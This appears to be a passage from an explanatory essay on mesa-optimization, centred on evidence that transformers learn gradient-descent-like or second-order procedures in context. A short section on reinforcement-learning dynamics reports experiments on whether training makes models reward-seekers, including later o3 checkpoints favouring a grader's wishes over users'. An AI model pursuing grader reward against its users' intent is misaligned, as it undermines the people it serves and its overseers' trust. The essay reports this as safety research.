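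Another commenter invented a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of text, and after each turn a standard scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the string with an unpredictable-looking one. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides the winner. Similar strings lead to completely different results, so a player has to calculate what each sequence of moves would produce. If the game always starts from an empty string, a player could use a table of about a thousand positions instead. But the commenter also proposed a one-player version with a random starting string, and no table can cover every possible start. Gradient descent would probably never find the solution, because a nearly correct version of SHA-256 does no better than guessing. The first commenter accepted the example but limited the claim about heuristics to "realistic"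 tasks, and could not define them.

Regression meets all three of the commenter's conditions. The options are weight vectors, their consequences are predictions for the example points, and their value is the squared error. A network can calculate all of this from its input. But a system that acts in a company or a city has to rely on an imperfect model of what its actions will do, so a wider search may just find more of the model's mistakes.

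### Selection during reinforcement learning

The toy model compares possible end results of training, but not how training reaches them. Recent work on reinforcement learning tries to describe that process with mathematics from evolutionary biology. It treats a type of behaviour or reasoning as a trait, which becomes more common if outputs with the trait earn more reward than outputs without it.

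The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of this kind to predict how behaviours change during reinforcement learning. If a share $p$ of a model's outputs shows some behaviour, the behaviour's *log-odds* are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The log-odds rise faster the more the behaviour's rewards exceed those of the alternatives. A rare behaviour can therefore catch up quickly. If this advantage stays constant, going from one output in a million to half of all outputs takes only twice as long as going from one in a thousand to half. The developers fitted the equation's learning constant to one run and compared its predictions with the results of 318 runs.

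A behaviour that never occurs gets no reward, so it can't spread this way. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation in which reward depends on the hidden quality of each action and not on a separate trait. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. If no action showed the trait, its frequency stayed at zero. By the same logic, reward could make search more common even if nobody rewarded search itself, but only if the network already searched sometimes.

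Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training setups and models. The framework predicts that, with compute fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

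The toy model suggests a reason why variation might select for learned optimizers. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. Splitting them evenly among ten environments gives a trick that works in only one environment 1,000 chances to improve, while splitting them among 1,000 environments gives it ten. A strategy that works everywhere can improve during all 10,000 attempts in either case. The environments could be different tasks or varied instances of one task, since the calculation depends only on how much a lesson from one environment helps in another.

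*Physics of RL*, the earlier toy model, compares two ways a system can work, one that reasons about reward and one that doesn't. Either can eventually reach a perfect score. In its simulations, greater variety favours reasoning about reward if that reasoning gives better results on average at the start and carries over between environments at least as well as the more specific skills do. The model also assumes that practising one way of working doesn't improve the other, which its author considers probably unrealistic. A commenter on the post adds that arithmetic generalizes well too and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training may thus favour general methods without favouring any particular goal.

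Experiments on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking have had mixed results. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing while its users or another authority wanted something else. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, and didn't find it. Both experiments compared stages of training rather than more and less varied training, so they don't test the prediction about variety.

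## How a transformer trained only on regression problems comes to run gradient descent

Regression is convenient for testing the argument that variation favours learned procedures, because researchers can generate as many instances as they like and know exactly what the standard methods would predict. In the basic experiment, the network receives example pairs $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$ and a query point $x_q$, and has to predict $w \cdot x_q$, where $w$ is a hidden vector that changes with every problem.

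Garg and colleagues showed how accurate such networks can be. A few months later, in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues used the same kind of problem to work out which method the networks learn.

### Which method the answers match

Methods that give similar answers on ordinary inputs often differ on unusual ones. Garg and colleagues gave their network example points that all had the same pattern of plus and minus signs, and a query that usually had a different pattern. A method that averages the nearest examples does badly on this test, but with 40 examples the network's error was only 0.004. They also used queries at right angles to every example. The examples then held no information about the answer, so the best guess was 0, and the network's output was close to that.

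The network wasn't running exact least squares, though. Tripling the regression problems' hidden weights raised its error from 0.0006 to 0.028, and tripling the inputs instead raised it to 0.58. Least squares would have made no error in either case.

Akyürek and colleagues compared a 16-layer transformer with several textbook methods on problems with eight unknown weights. For almost any number of examples, its predictions differed from those of least squares by a squared error of less than 0.01, and they were much further from those of nearest-neighbour averaging or a single step of gradient descent. This held even with fewer than eight examples, when many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. In that case, least squares conventionally gives the shortest such vector, and the network's predictions matched that vector's.

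They then added random noise to the outputs. The best method in this case is *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty for large weights to the squared error:

$$\hat{w} = \left(X^\top X + \lambda I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the example inputs, $y$ is the list of their outputs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The noisier the data, the larger $\lambda$ should be. At every noise level tested, the $\lambda$ that best described the network was also the one that gives the lowest expected error.

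Smaller networks came closest to other methods. A one-layer transformer was closest to a single gradient step, though even that match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, even though the data had no noise, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. The regression problems were the same in each case, so the procedure a network learns depends on how much it can compute as well as on how the problems vary.

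The same researchers looked for traces of these methods inside the network by training small extra networks, called *probes*, to read quantities from its internal activations. The probes could recover $X^\top y$, a sum that both gradient descent and ridge regression need, from around layer 7, and the least-squares weight vector from around layer 12. A successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the network uses it. The researchers also probed a control transformer, trained on the same job with a $w$ that never changed, so it had no need to learn anything from its examples. The probes did significantly worse at recovering $X^\top y$ from the control. The two networks had the same inputs, outputs and loss, and differed only in whether the instances needed different solutions.

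### One attention layer as one gradient step

A trained network can run gradient descent on the examples in its input only if some setting of its weights implements it. Akyürek and colleagues proved that such weights exist by building a gradient step from simpler operations, such as copying and multiplying, spread over several layers. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, gives a much simpler construction that needs only one attention layer.

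Take the average squared error on the examples, with a factor of one half for convenience:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

If the first guess is $w = 0$, the gradient is just $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives the guess $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i y_i x_i$, and its prediction for the query is

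$$\hat{y} = w_1 \cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

An attention layer computes something very similar. It turns each item in the input into three vectors, a *key*, a *value* and a *query*, by multiplying it by matrices that training has set. To update an item, the layer multiplies that item's query with every key to get a score for each pair, and then adds up the values in proportion to the scores. Standard transformers first pass the scores through a function called *softmax*, which makes them positive and makes them sum to 1. *Linear attention* leaves out this step, so the layer's output for an item with query $q$ is

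$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \,(k_i \cdot q)$$

If the keys are the example inputs $x_i$, the values are the outputs $y_i$ and the query is $x_q$, this is the same sum as in the gradient step. The matrices only have to pick out the right part of each item and multiply the result by $\eta/n$. The layer computes the prediction that $w_1$ would make directly from the examples, without computing the vector $w_1$ itself.

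The network hasn't stored $w_1$ for the next layer to start from, so the first layer also replaces each $y_i$ with the part that $w_1$ fails to explain, $y_i - w_1 \cdot x_i$. The next layer can then start from zero again and fit what is left. Subtracting from the targets has the same effect on the errors as changing the weights, so $K$ layers can carry out $K$ steps of gradient descent.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3. The hidden weight is 2, so the right answer is 6. With a learning rate of 0.2 and two examples, $\eta/n$ is 0.1. The scores are $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$, so the first layer's prediction is $0.1 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 3$. This corresponds to a weight of 1, which predicts 1 and 2 for the two examples. Their actual outputs are 2 and 4, so errors of 1 and 2 remain for the next layer.

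| Layer | Outputs left to explain | Added to the prediction | Prediction at 3 | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 and 4 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 1.75 |

Each layer halves the remaining error, so the prediction approaches 6 without reaching it. A learning rate of 0.4 would have given exactly 6 after one layer, but the best rate depends on the example points, and the layer has to use one rate for every problem. If the examples were (3, 6) and (4, 8), a rate of 0.2 would be too high. The first prediction would be 15, the second −7.5, and later ones would swing even further from 6. Training has to find a rate that works well on average across the problems it draws, so the learned procedure is adapted to the training distribution even though it stores no particular answer.

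### What training finds

Training might not find these weights. To test whether it does, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on problems with ten unknown weights and ten examples, and compared it with one step of gradient descent at the best possible learning rate. On 10,000 new problems, the two had the same average error and made nearly identical predictions.

Two different calculations can give the same answers, so the researchers also compared the weights. The trained matrices looked like the constructed ones once the researchers had corrected for differences in scale that don't affect the output, such as doubling one matrix and halving another. A network built by averaging the two sets of weights also had the same error as the trained and constructed networks, which would be surprising if those two worked differently.

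When the researchers tested the trained layer on inputs from a wider range than in training, its error rose in the same way as the gradient step's. They also applied the layer repeatedly to its own output, although they had trained it to be used once. With full-size updates, both the layer and gradient descent soon diverged. When the researchers reduced each update by a quarter, both kept lowering the error for 50 rounds. This is good evidence that the layer had learned a rule for improving an estimate, and not just a formula for one good prediction.

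The sensitivity to the range of inputs may also help explain why Garg and colleagues' network performed better with tripled weights than with tripled inputs. Tripling the weights $w$ triples every quantity in gradient descent and leaves the relative error unchanged, while tripling the inputs can make a fixed learning rate much too high. However, their network had 12 standard layers and could have failed on large inputs for other reasons.

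Networks with several layers of linear attention did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Gradient descent is slow when the example inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a learning rate low enough for the steepest direction makes little progress in the flattest. The trained networks reduced this problem by changing the inputs from layer to layer, roughly according to

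$$x_j \leftarrow \left(I - \gamma X^\top X\right) x_j$$

where $\gamma$ is a small number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. For instance, if the error surface is four times as steep in one direction as in another, with steepnesses of 4 and 1, then $\gamma = 0.1$ changes them to 1.44 and 0.81, so that one is less than twice the other. The researchers call gradient descent with this correction *GD++*. With a learning rate and a $\gamma$ tuned separately for each of five layers, it matched the predictions of a trained five-layer network almost perfectly.

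The evidence from the weights is weaker for these deeper networks. Averaging still worked for a network that applied one layer repeatedly, but it increased the error when each of the five layers had its own weights, perhaps because the researchers' method of correcting for scale was too simple. The claim that those five layers perform GD++ therefore rests mainly on how they behave.

In most of these experiments, each $x_i$ was in the same vector as its $y_i$, so the network didn't have to pair them. When the researchers supplied inputs and outputs as separate items, as Garg and colleagues had done, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two. Its first layer seemed to copy each output next to its input. Training also took about ten times as long and worked only if the copying layer used softmax.

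Networks often made no visible progress for a long time during training and then improved suddenly. Garg and colleagues also saw this, and they shortened the wait by starting with easier problems, in which all but five of the 20 numbers in each input were zero. Without this easier start, a network trained on problems with 50 unknown weights had barely improved after 500,000 updates. This resembles the case Hubinger and colleagues worried about, in which a large part of a search procedure must be in place before it improves performance at all.

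### What mathematicians have proved

For one layer of linear attention, there are proofs as well as experiments. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that the weights with the lowest possible training loss make the layer perform one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent. This variant multiplies the gradient by a matrix $A$, so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others:

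$$w \leftarrow w - A\,\nabla L(w)$$

When the inputs vary equally in all directions, $A$ is just an ordinary learning rate. If each input has $d$ independent normal components with variance 1, and so do the hidden weight vectors, the best rate is

$$\eta = \frac{n}{n + d + 1}$$

The best layer's step size is about 0.48 with ten examples and ten unknown weights, and about 0.99 with 1,000 examples. Taking shorter steps when there is little data limits the error from an unrepresentative set of examples.

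We can also use the formula to calculate the lowest average error a single gradient step can reach. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, it is $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$. For the problems used by Garg and colleagues, with $d = 20$ unknown weights and $n = 40$ examples, that is about 0.34. Their 12-layer network had an error below 0.001, so it must compute something far more accurate than one gradient step.

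*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves a similar result for noisy data, and the proof shows where the gradient step comes from. It rewrites the training loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implicit weight vector and the ridge regression solution. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix, but a layer of linear attention can only multiply and add. Because the random inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the closest the layer can get to the ridge solution is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which is what one gradient step from zero produces.

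When the outputs come from a random neural network instead of a straight line, the best single layer still takes one gradient step of *linear* regression, although no straight line fits the data. One-layer networks perform a gradient step partly because they can do little else, so these results are weaker evidence than they might seem about what a larger network would learn.

Knowing which weights are best doesn't guarantee that training will reach them. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that, for a one-layer transformer, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and suitable starting weights leads to the best solution.

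Much less is certain for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues found the best weights for two layers, but only after fixing most entries in the matrices at zero and requiring the rest to be symmetric. They show that any network with those entries fixed performs some kind of preconditioned gradient descent. The theorem therefore identifies the best version of gradient descent for such a network, but doesn't show that gradient descent beats other methods.

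For any number of layers, Ahn and colleagues proved that some weights that carry out preconditioned gradient descent, one step per layer, are *critical points* or come arbitrarily close to being critical. A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient of the training loss is zero. The loss can have several, and training can stop at one that isn't the best. They proved the same result for some weights that carry out a form of GD++. They didn't prove that any of these weights are the best, or that training leads to them.

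Their experiments suggest that it does, at least in small cases. They trained three-layer networks of the restricted kinds on problems with five unknown weights, where the inputs varied much less in some directions than in others. The loss fell almost to zero, and the trained matrices approached the ones in the theorems, which compensate for the uneven inputs.

Theorists have since obtained stronger results for *looped* transformers, which apply one layer several times with the same weights. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) proves that the best weights for a looped network with linear attention perform several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. However, *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) reports that the network in that analysis is provably no better than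 one that takes a single step. It gives an improved analysis in which even two loops do better than one layer.

### From regression to predicting sequences

In all these experiments, the researchers laid out the examples as a regression problem and trained the network to solve it. Language models don't get this help, because they are trained to predict what comes next in a sequence. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues therefore trained transformers only to predict the next item in sequences of artificial data.

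In the simplest version, each item $s_t$ is a list of numbers, and the next item is $s_{t+1} = W s_t$ plus a little noise, where $W$ is a hidden matrix. The researchers drew a new $W$ at random for every sequence, to imitate the variety of the text that language models learn from. They point out that to reach the lowest possible loss, a network has to work out how each sequence behaves from the sequence itself, because memorizing a single $W$ isn't enough.

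There is a regression problem hidden in every such sequence, since each item is an input whose output is the next item. If $\Phi$ is a guess at $W$, its error on the sequence so far is

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \left\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \right\rVert^2$$

The trained networks learned to form these input-output pairs. In a seven-layer transformer, the first layer attended almost entirely to the current item and the one before it, and a probe could recover the previous item from the layer's output. The later layers could then use each input together with its output.

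To study those later layers, von Oswald and colleagues first used simplified networks with linear attention and gave them the pairs already formed. A single layer learned to take one gradient step on $L_t$, with almost no deviation. Training set both the learning rate and the starting guess for $\Phi$.

The trained weights of the six-layer network were so regular that a formula with 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each part of a layer with almost no loss. The researchers found the formula hard to interpret, so they used probes instead. From layer to layer, the probes recovered the next item more accurately, as one would expect if the network were gradually improving a prediction. They also got better at recovering a version of the current item corrected for uneven variation in the data. The researchers conclude that the network reduces the error $L_t$ while transforming the data so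 that the error falls faster.

They then wrote down an idealized procedure that applies such corrections over several layers and finishes with a gradient step. Its error nearly matched that of a trained network with the same number of layers, although they had tuned the procedure only to predict well, not to imitate the network. The match also held for standard transformers with softmax and all the other usual parts, including on sequences with hidden variables or nonlinear rules.

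In another test, they replaced individual softmax layers in a standard transformer with linear ones trained to imitate them. When the items contained enough numbers, this made little difference except in the first layer. The later layers evidently behaved much like linear attention, while the first needed softmax to copy.

The most telling result may be a mistake that the networks shared with least squares. The researchers gave the trained networks ordinary regression problems, written as an input, its output, the next input and so on. The networks had never trained on such problems, but their predictions improved as they received more examples. At first, however, their error briefly rose, because they treated every neighbouring pair as an example and so also predicted each new input from the previous, unrelated output. When least squares is applied to every neighbouring pair, its error also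 rises at first. Language models sometimes show a similar early rise, and the researchers suggest that treating unrelated neighbours as examples may be one cause.

Von Oswald and colleagues call the procedure *mesa-optimization* because the network learns it in training rather than having it built in. They present their networks as a toy example of what Hubinger and colleagues had described in theory. A single layer evaluates one fixed formula, which is hard to call a search. A deeper network produces successively better estimates, and the objective $L_t$ explains their direction, but the network doesn't compare candidates and never has to compute $L_t$. Hubinger and colleagues require an explicitly represented objective, so even the deeper networks may not qualify if that condition is read strictly.

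### Simplified networks and artificial data

The most exact results are all for linear attention, which standard transformers don't use. When von Oswald and Niklasson's group put softmax back into a one-layer network in 2022, the network could no longer match a gradient step. Adding a second set of attention matrices (a second *head*) made the match much closer, because the unwanted effects of softmax in the two heads largely cancelled out, but the network still fell slightly short. Normalizing the data between layers, another standard feature, also made the match worse.

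*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) supports this account of softmax. In the one-layer networks it studies, training produced one positive and one negative head, which together approximated a corrected gradient step. Linear attention is still common in theoretical work, including *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026). The first of these 2026 papers gives weights for a network whose output approximately matches two gradient steps when there are many examples.

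The networks were also tiny compared with large language models, which have many billions of weights. The data suited the method unusually well, because every problem came from the same simple family, for which least squares is the best method or close to it, and new problems were practically unlimited. A network trained on only a limited number of different vectors may learn something else. Researchers disagree about whether gradient descent correctly describes what deep networks learn, even in the basic experiment.

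Training on other kinds of instances leads to other procedures. Garg and colleagues also trained networks on problems in which only three of the 20 hidden weights were nonzero. These networks outperformed least squares and did about as well as Lasso, a method that takes advantage of the zeros. Lasso has no direct formula, so ordinary programs find its answer by repeated improvement, while the network produced its answer in one pass. On problems generated by small decision trees, which classify a point through a series of yes-or-no questions, the network's error after 100 examples was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for learning such trees. Nobody had programmed the network with a method for learning decision trees, and Garg and colleagues suggest that researchers might discover new algorithms by working out how such networks compute their answers.

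Von Oswald and colleagues also built the procedure into a network deliberately, by designing a *mesa-layer* that solves the least-squares problem completely in a single layer. A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer predicted their artificial sequences better than any other they tried. Standard transformers came closer to its performance as they got deeper, as one would expect if they approximate least squares a little further with every layer. *MesaNet* (2025) applies the idea to language models, and its model ranked first or second on average in tests of recalling information from the input. But the solver is built into that model, so these scores don't show that an ordinary language model learns one from text.

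## Whether the learned procedure is really gradient descent

If each layer of a transformer takes one gradient step, a 12-layer network can take only 12 steps. Gradient descent may need thousands when the example inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that trained transformers still do well on such data. They argue that the networks behave more like *second-order* methods, which use the curvature of the error surface as well as its slope.

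### Inverting a matrix step by step

Least squares has a direct formula, $\hat{w} = S^{-1} X^\top y$, where $S = X^\top X$. The hard part is inverting $S$. Newton's iteration does this with only multiplication and subtraction, by improving a guess $M_k$ at the inverse:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

Suppose $S$ is just the number 4, so its inverse is 0.25, and the first guess is 0.1. The next guesses are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. Each step squares the relative error, which falls from 0.6 to 0.36, 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003. Gradient descent instead multiplies the error by the same factor at every step. If that factor is 0.6, the error from the same first guess is still 0.08 after four steps.

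If Newton's iteration starts from $M_0 = \eta I$, its weights after $k$ steps are exactly those that gradient descent on $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$ reaches after $2^k$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. Ten Newton steps therefore give the same weights as 1,024 gradient steps. Gradient descent also makes every prediction that Newton's iteration makes, along with many that Newton's iteration skips, so a single prediction can't show which method produced it.

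### Matching layers to steps

Fu and colleagues therefore compared how fast the predictions improve. They trained a 12-layer network in the same way as Garg and colleagues and then froze it. For each layer, they trained a new *readout*, which predicts the answer from that layer's output. They looked for the number of Newton steps, and the number of gradient steps, whose errors were most similar to that layer's.

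Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced the predictions by about three Newton steps. Gradient descent matched the later layers about as well, but the number of steps required grew exponentially from layer to layer, and some single layers were equivalent to hundreds of gradient steps. The last few layers' predictions were essentially the least-squares solution.

The gap is widest when $S$ has a high *condition number*, the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. If the ratio is 100, a learning rate that eliminates the error in the steepest direction in one step removes only 1% of the error per step in the flattest. Gradient descent then takes nearly 700 steps to cut the error in the flattest direction to a thousandth, while Newton's iteration takes ten steps from the same start.

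In Fu and colleagues' test, the inputs had a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The 12-layer network did about as well as 21 Newton steps, just as it did on evenly spread inputs. The researchers drew the directions at random for each problem, so the network couldn't have learned one fixed correction during training.

This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but much weaker evidence for Newton's iteration. BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, also improved at a rate similar to the network's from layer to layer, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can perform $k$ Newton steps in $k + 8$ layers. That construction would need 29 layers for 21 steps, so the 12-layer network must work some other way.

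Some versions of gradient descent are also this fast. In the GD++ rule that von Oswald and colleagues found, each layer corrects inputs that earlier layers have already corrected. After $k$ layers, the prediction can contain powers of $S$ up to roughly $3^k$, whereas $k$ plain gradient steps reach only about the $k$-th power. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) describes the layers of linear transformers as a complex variant of preconditioned gradient descent with something like momentum. Fu and colleagues say that result supports their view, because the variant implicitly inverts the matrix and converges at a second-order rate.

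Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, instead analysed trained weights. They trained a linear transformer to fill in missing blocks of matrices, wrote out algebraically what its layers computed, and found the same update rule in three settings. They proved that the rule has second-order convergence when the network has access to all the data. Plain gradient descent is therefore too simple a description of what linear transformers learn, and whether the faster rule still counts as gradient descent depends partly on how the term is defined.

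Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, showed that two layers of linear attention are enough for one Newton step of matrix inversion, where an earlier construction needed 13. They also extended the approach to logistic regression, which sorts points into two classes and has no direct formula. Their construction needs only about $\log\log(1/\epsilon)$ layers for an error of $\epsilon$, but its width grows as $1/\epsilon^8$. For an error of 0.1, that is on the order of 100 million, so the construction is weak evidence about what ordinary networks do. The transformers they trained outperformed Newton's method in the early layers, which again suggests that trained transformers don't quite implement Newton's method.

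### Different methods, nearly the same predictions

The rival methods are hard to tell apart when there are many examples and the inputs vary equally in all directions. $S$ is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so multiplying by its inverse is almost the same as dividing by a number, and one gradient step with the right learning rate nearly gives the least-squares answer.

Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, had to avoid such data for this reason. They studied a one-layer linear transformer that writes out successive guesses at the hidden weights. Training first teaches it to copy the steps of gradient descent, and then rewards it only for getting close to the true weights. They proved that, in the second stage, the network comes to approximate the Heavy-Ball method:

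$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla L(w_t) + \beta_t (w_t - w_{t-1})$$

The last term carries over part of the previous step, which speeds up progress along flat directions. Nobody had shown the network this method. With as many examples as earlier work used, Heavy-Ball and gradient descent converge at the same rate, so Cai and Cao kept the number of examples proportional to the number of unknown weights. Their proof also relies on a special starting point and on holding one block of weights at zero.

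A network may not learn its teacher's method even if the teacher never changes. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, proved this for a layer of softmax attention trained to imitate one gradient step on a classification problem. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-y_i\, \theta \cdot x_i}$$

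where each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1. The trained layer doesn't subtract a multiple of $\nabla L$, as its teacher does, but a multiple of $\nabla L / L$. This is *normalized* gradient descent, and it comes from softmax, which divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. That sum is the loss, apart from the factor $n$. At $\theta = 0$ the loss is 1, so the two methods take the same step there. As the loss shrinks, ordinary gradient descent slows down while the normalized version keeps moving.

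Layer normalization, another standard part of a transformer, makes a closed-form solution possible. For a line with a slope and an intercept, the least-squares prediction at a point $u$ is

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + \frac{C}{V}(u - \bar{x})$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the inputs and outputs, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the outputs. Linear attention can compute all four quantities by multiplying and adding, but it can't divide $C$ by $V$. Layer normalization divides every internal vector by the standard deviation of its entries. Katsuyuki Hagiwara therefore constructed a two-layer network that puts $V$ and $-V$ into two entries of a vector and tiny multiples of $C(u - \bar{x})$ into the other two. The standard deviation is then almost exactly proportional to $V$, so normalizing the vector carries out the division.

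Hagiwara measured the correlation between the division inside trained networks and $1/V$ to see whether training finds this solution. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, the correlation was above 0.9 in only two of ten training runs, and the most accurate run had a correlation of 0.51. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* improves the construction by keeping the prediction point out of the averages, and again two of the ten runs had a correlation above 0.9. The table shows those two runs, two others with similar accuracy, and gradient descent at the best learning rate Hagiwara tried.

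| Method | Average squared difference from least squares | Correlation with $1/V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training run 1 | 0.000058 | 0.97 |
| Training run 5 | 0.000109 | 0.99 |
| Training run 6 | 0.000095 | 0.35 |
| Training run 10 | 0.000090 | 0.46 |
| Four gradient steps | 0.000061 | – |

Run 1's accuracy is consistent with four gradient steps, but the network divides internally, which suggests it uses the direct formula instead. Two layers are also probably too few for four steps. Runs 6 and 10 seem to have learned a method different from both. Hagiwara trained the networks to output the least-squares answer rather than the noisy data, which may have made the formula easier to find.

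Networks with perfect training scores can still have learned different procedures. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) gives an example using a linear transformer that refines its answer several times before giving it. Training with more rounds of refinement moves the network closer to a general gradient-descent solver and improves its results on unfamiliar data, although its loss on familiar data is zero either way.

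Misleading inputs can expose such differences. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, altered a few examples so that a network would output a number of their choice. One gradient step is easy to manipulate because its prediction is a sum over the examples, so a large enough change to a single output $y_i$ can produce almost any answer. But examples that fooled one-step gradient descent or least squares often failed to fool standard transformers. Among larger transformers, examples that fooled one often failed to fool another that differed only in its random starting weights, even though the two were about equally accurate on ordinary problems. The networks may have learned different algorithms, or they may have learned similar approximations that fail on different inputs.

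### Evidence from inside the network

Akyürek and colleagues' probes recovered the least-squares weights from a network's later layers, but *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives more reason to be careful with such results. It reports that probes fitted by ordinary least squares tend to pick out directions in which a network's activations barely vary. The probes read the target quantity accurately, but changing the activations along those directions doesn't affect the output. This happened in both a toy transformer and Llama-2-7B. Ridge regression probes worked much better when the researchers chose the penalty by its effect on the output.

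Darade and Thorat (2026) give a clear example in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit at position $D$ is $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$, so a natural guess is that the network computes $N/B^D$ as an intermediate step. A probe at the position where the network reads $D$ explained 96% of the variation in this quotient.

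The researchers then replaced the information that the output positions receive from there with the corresponding information from another problem. If the other problem had a different $N$ or $B$, the answer never changed. If it had a different $D$, the network gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient was present there, but this route passed on only $D$. The researchers also searched for the connections that matter most and found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output mostly by separate routes and combine late.

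The readouts that Fu and colleagues trained for each layer have the same weakness as probes. Replacing all the outputs $y_i$ halfway through the network could distinguish Newton's iteration from gradient descent more clearly. Newton's iteration inverts a matrix that depends only on the inputs $x_i$, and it needs the outputs only at the end. It would therefore still solve the new problem correctly, whereas gradient descent would already have partly fitted the old outputs.

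### Language models trained on text

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that transformers trained on regression problems can run gradient descent, but that this doesn't show that language models do. They tested LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, by comparing its answers after reading a few examples with its answers after fine-tuning on the same examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't matter. But when the researchers tried ten different orders of eight examples from a news-sorting test, the model's in-context answers varied far more than those of the fine-tuned versions. The two procedures also favoured different next words. Fine-tuning needed many more examples, and its accuracy on the news test rose from 42% with eight to 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues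 suggest that the model may recognize a familiar task from the examples and use what it learned in earlier training.

They make a strong case that in-context learning does not amount to fine-tuning the whole model. Their case against the idea that a model fits some small internal model by gradient descent is weaker, because they tried only a few candidates for where that might happen and concede they couldn't search them all. They also object that some matrices in the constructed weights would be more than 99.99% zeros, unlike LLaMA's. But a change of coordinates inside the network could fill in those zeros without affecting the output. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

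*Learning without training* (2025) still calls implicit gradient descent a prominent hypothesis about in-context learning, and notes that work on standard transformers has largely used prompts made of input-output pairs. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) finds that in-context learning in language models resembles both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the resemblance doesn't favour either explanation.

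Evidence from inside language models partly suggests a different mechanism. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Yin and Steinhardt found that larger language models learn from a few examples mainly through *function-vector heads*, which are attention heads that pass on a compact representation of the task the examples illustrate. This seems more like recognizing a task than fitting a model to data, although a network could do both. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) looked for known algorithms in language models predicting artificial sequences. In one test on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, the probes scored well, but changing the activations they identified didn't have the expected effect.

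### Searching for an answer or calculating it

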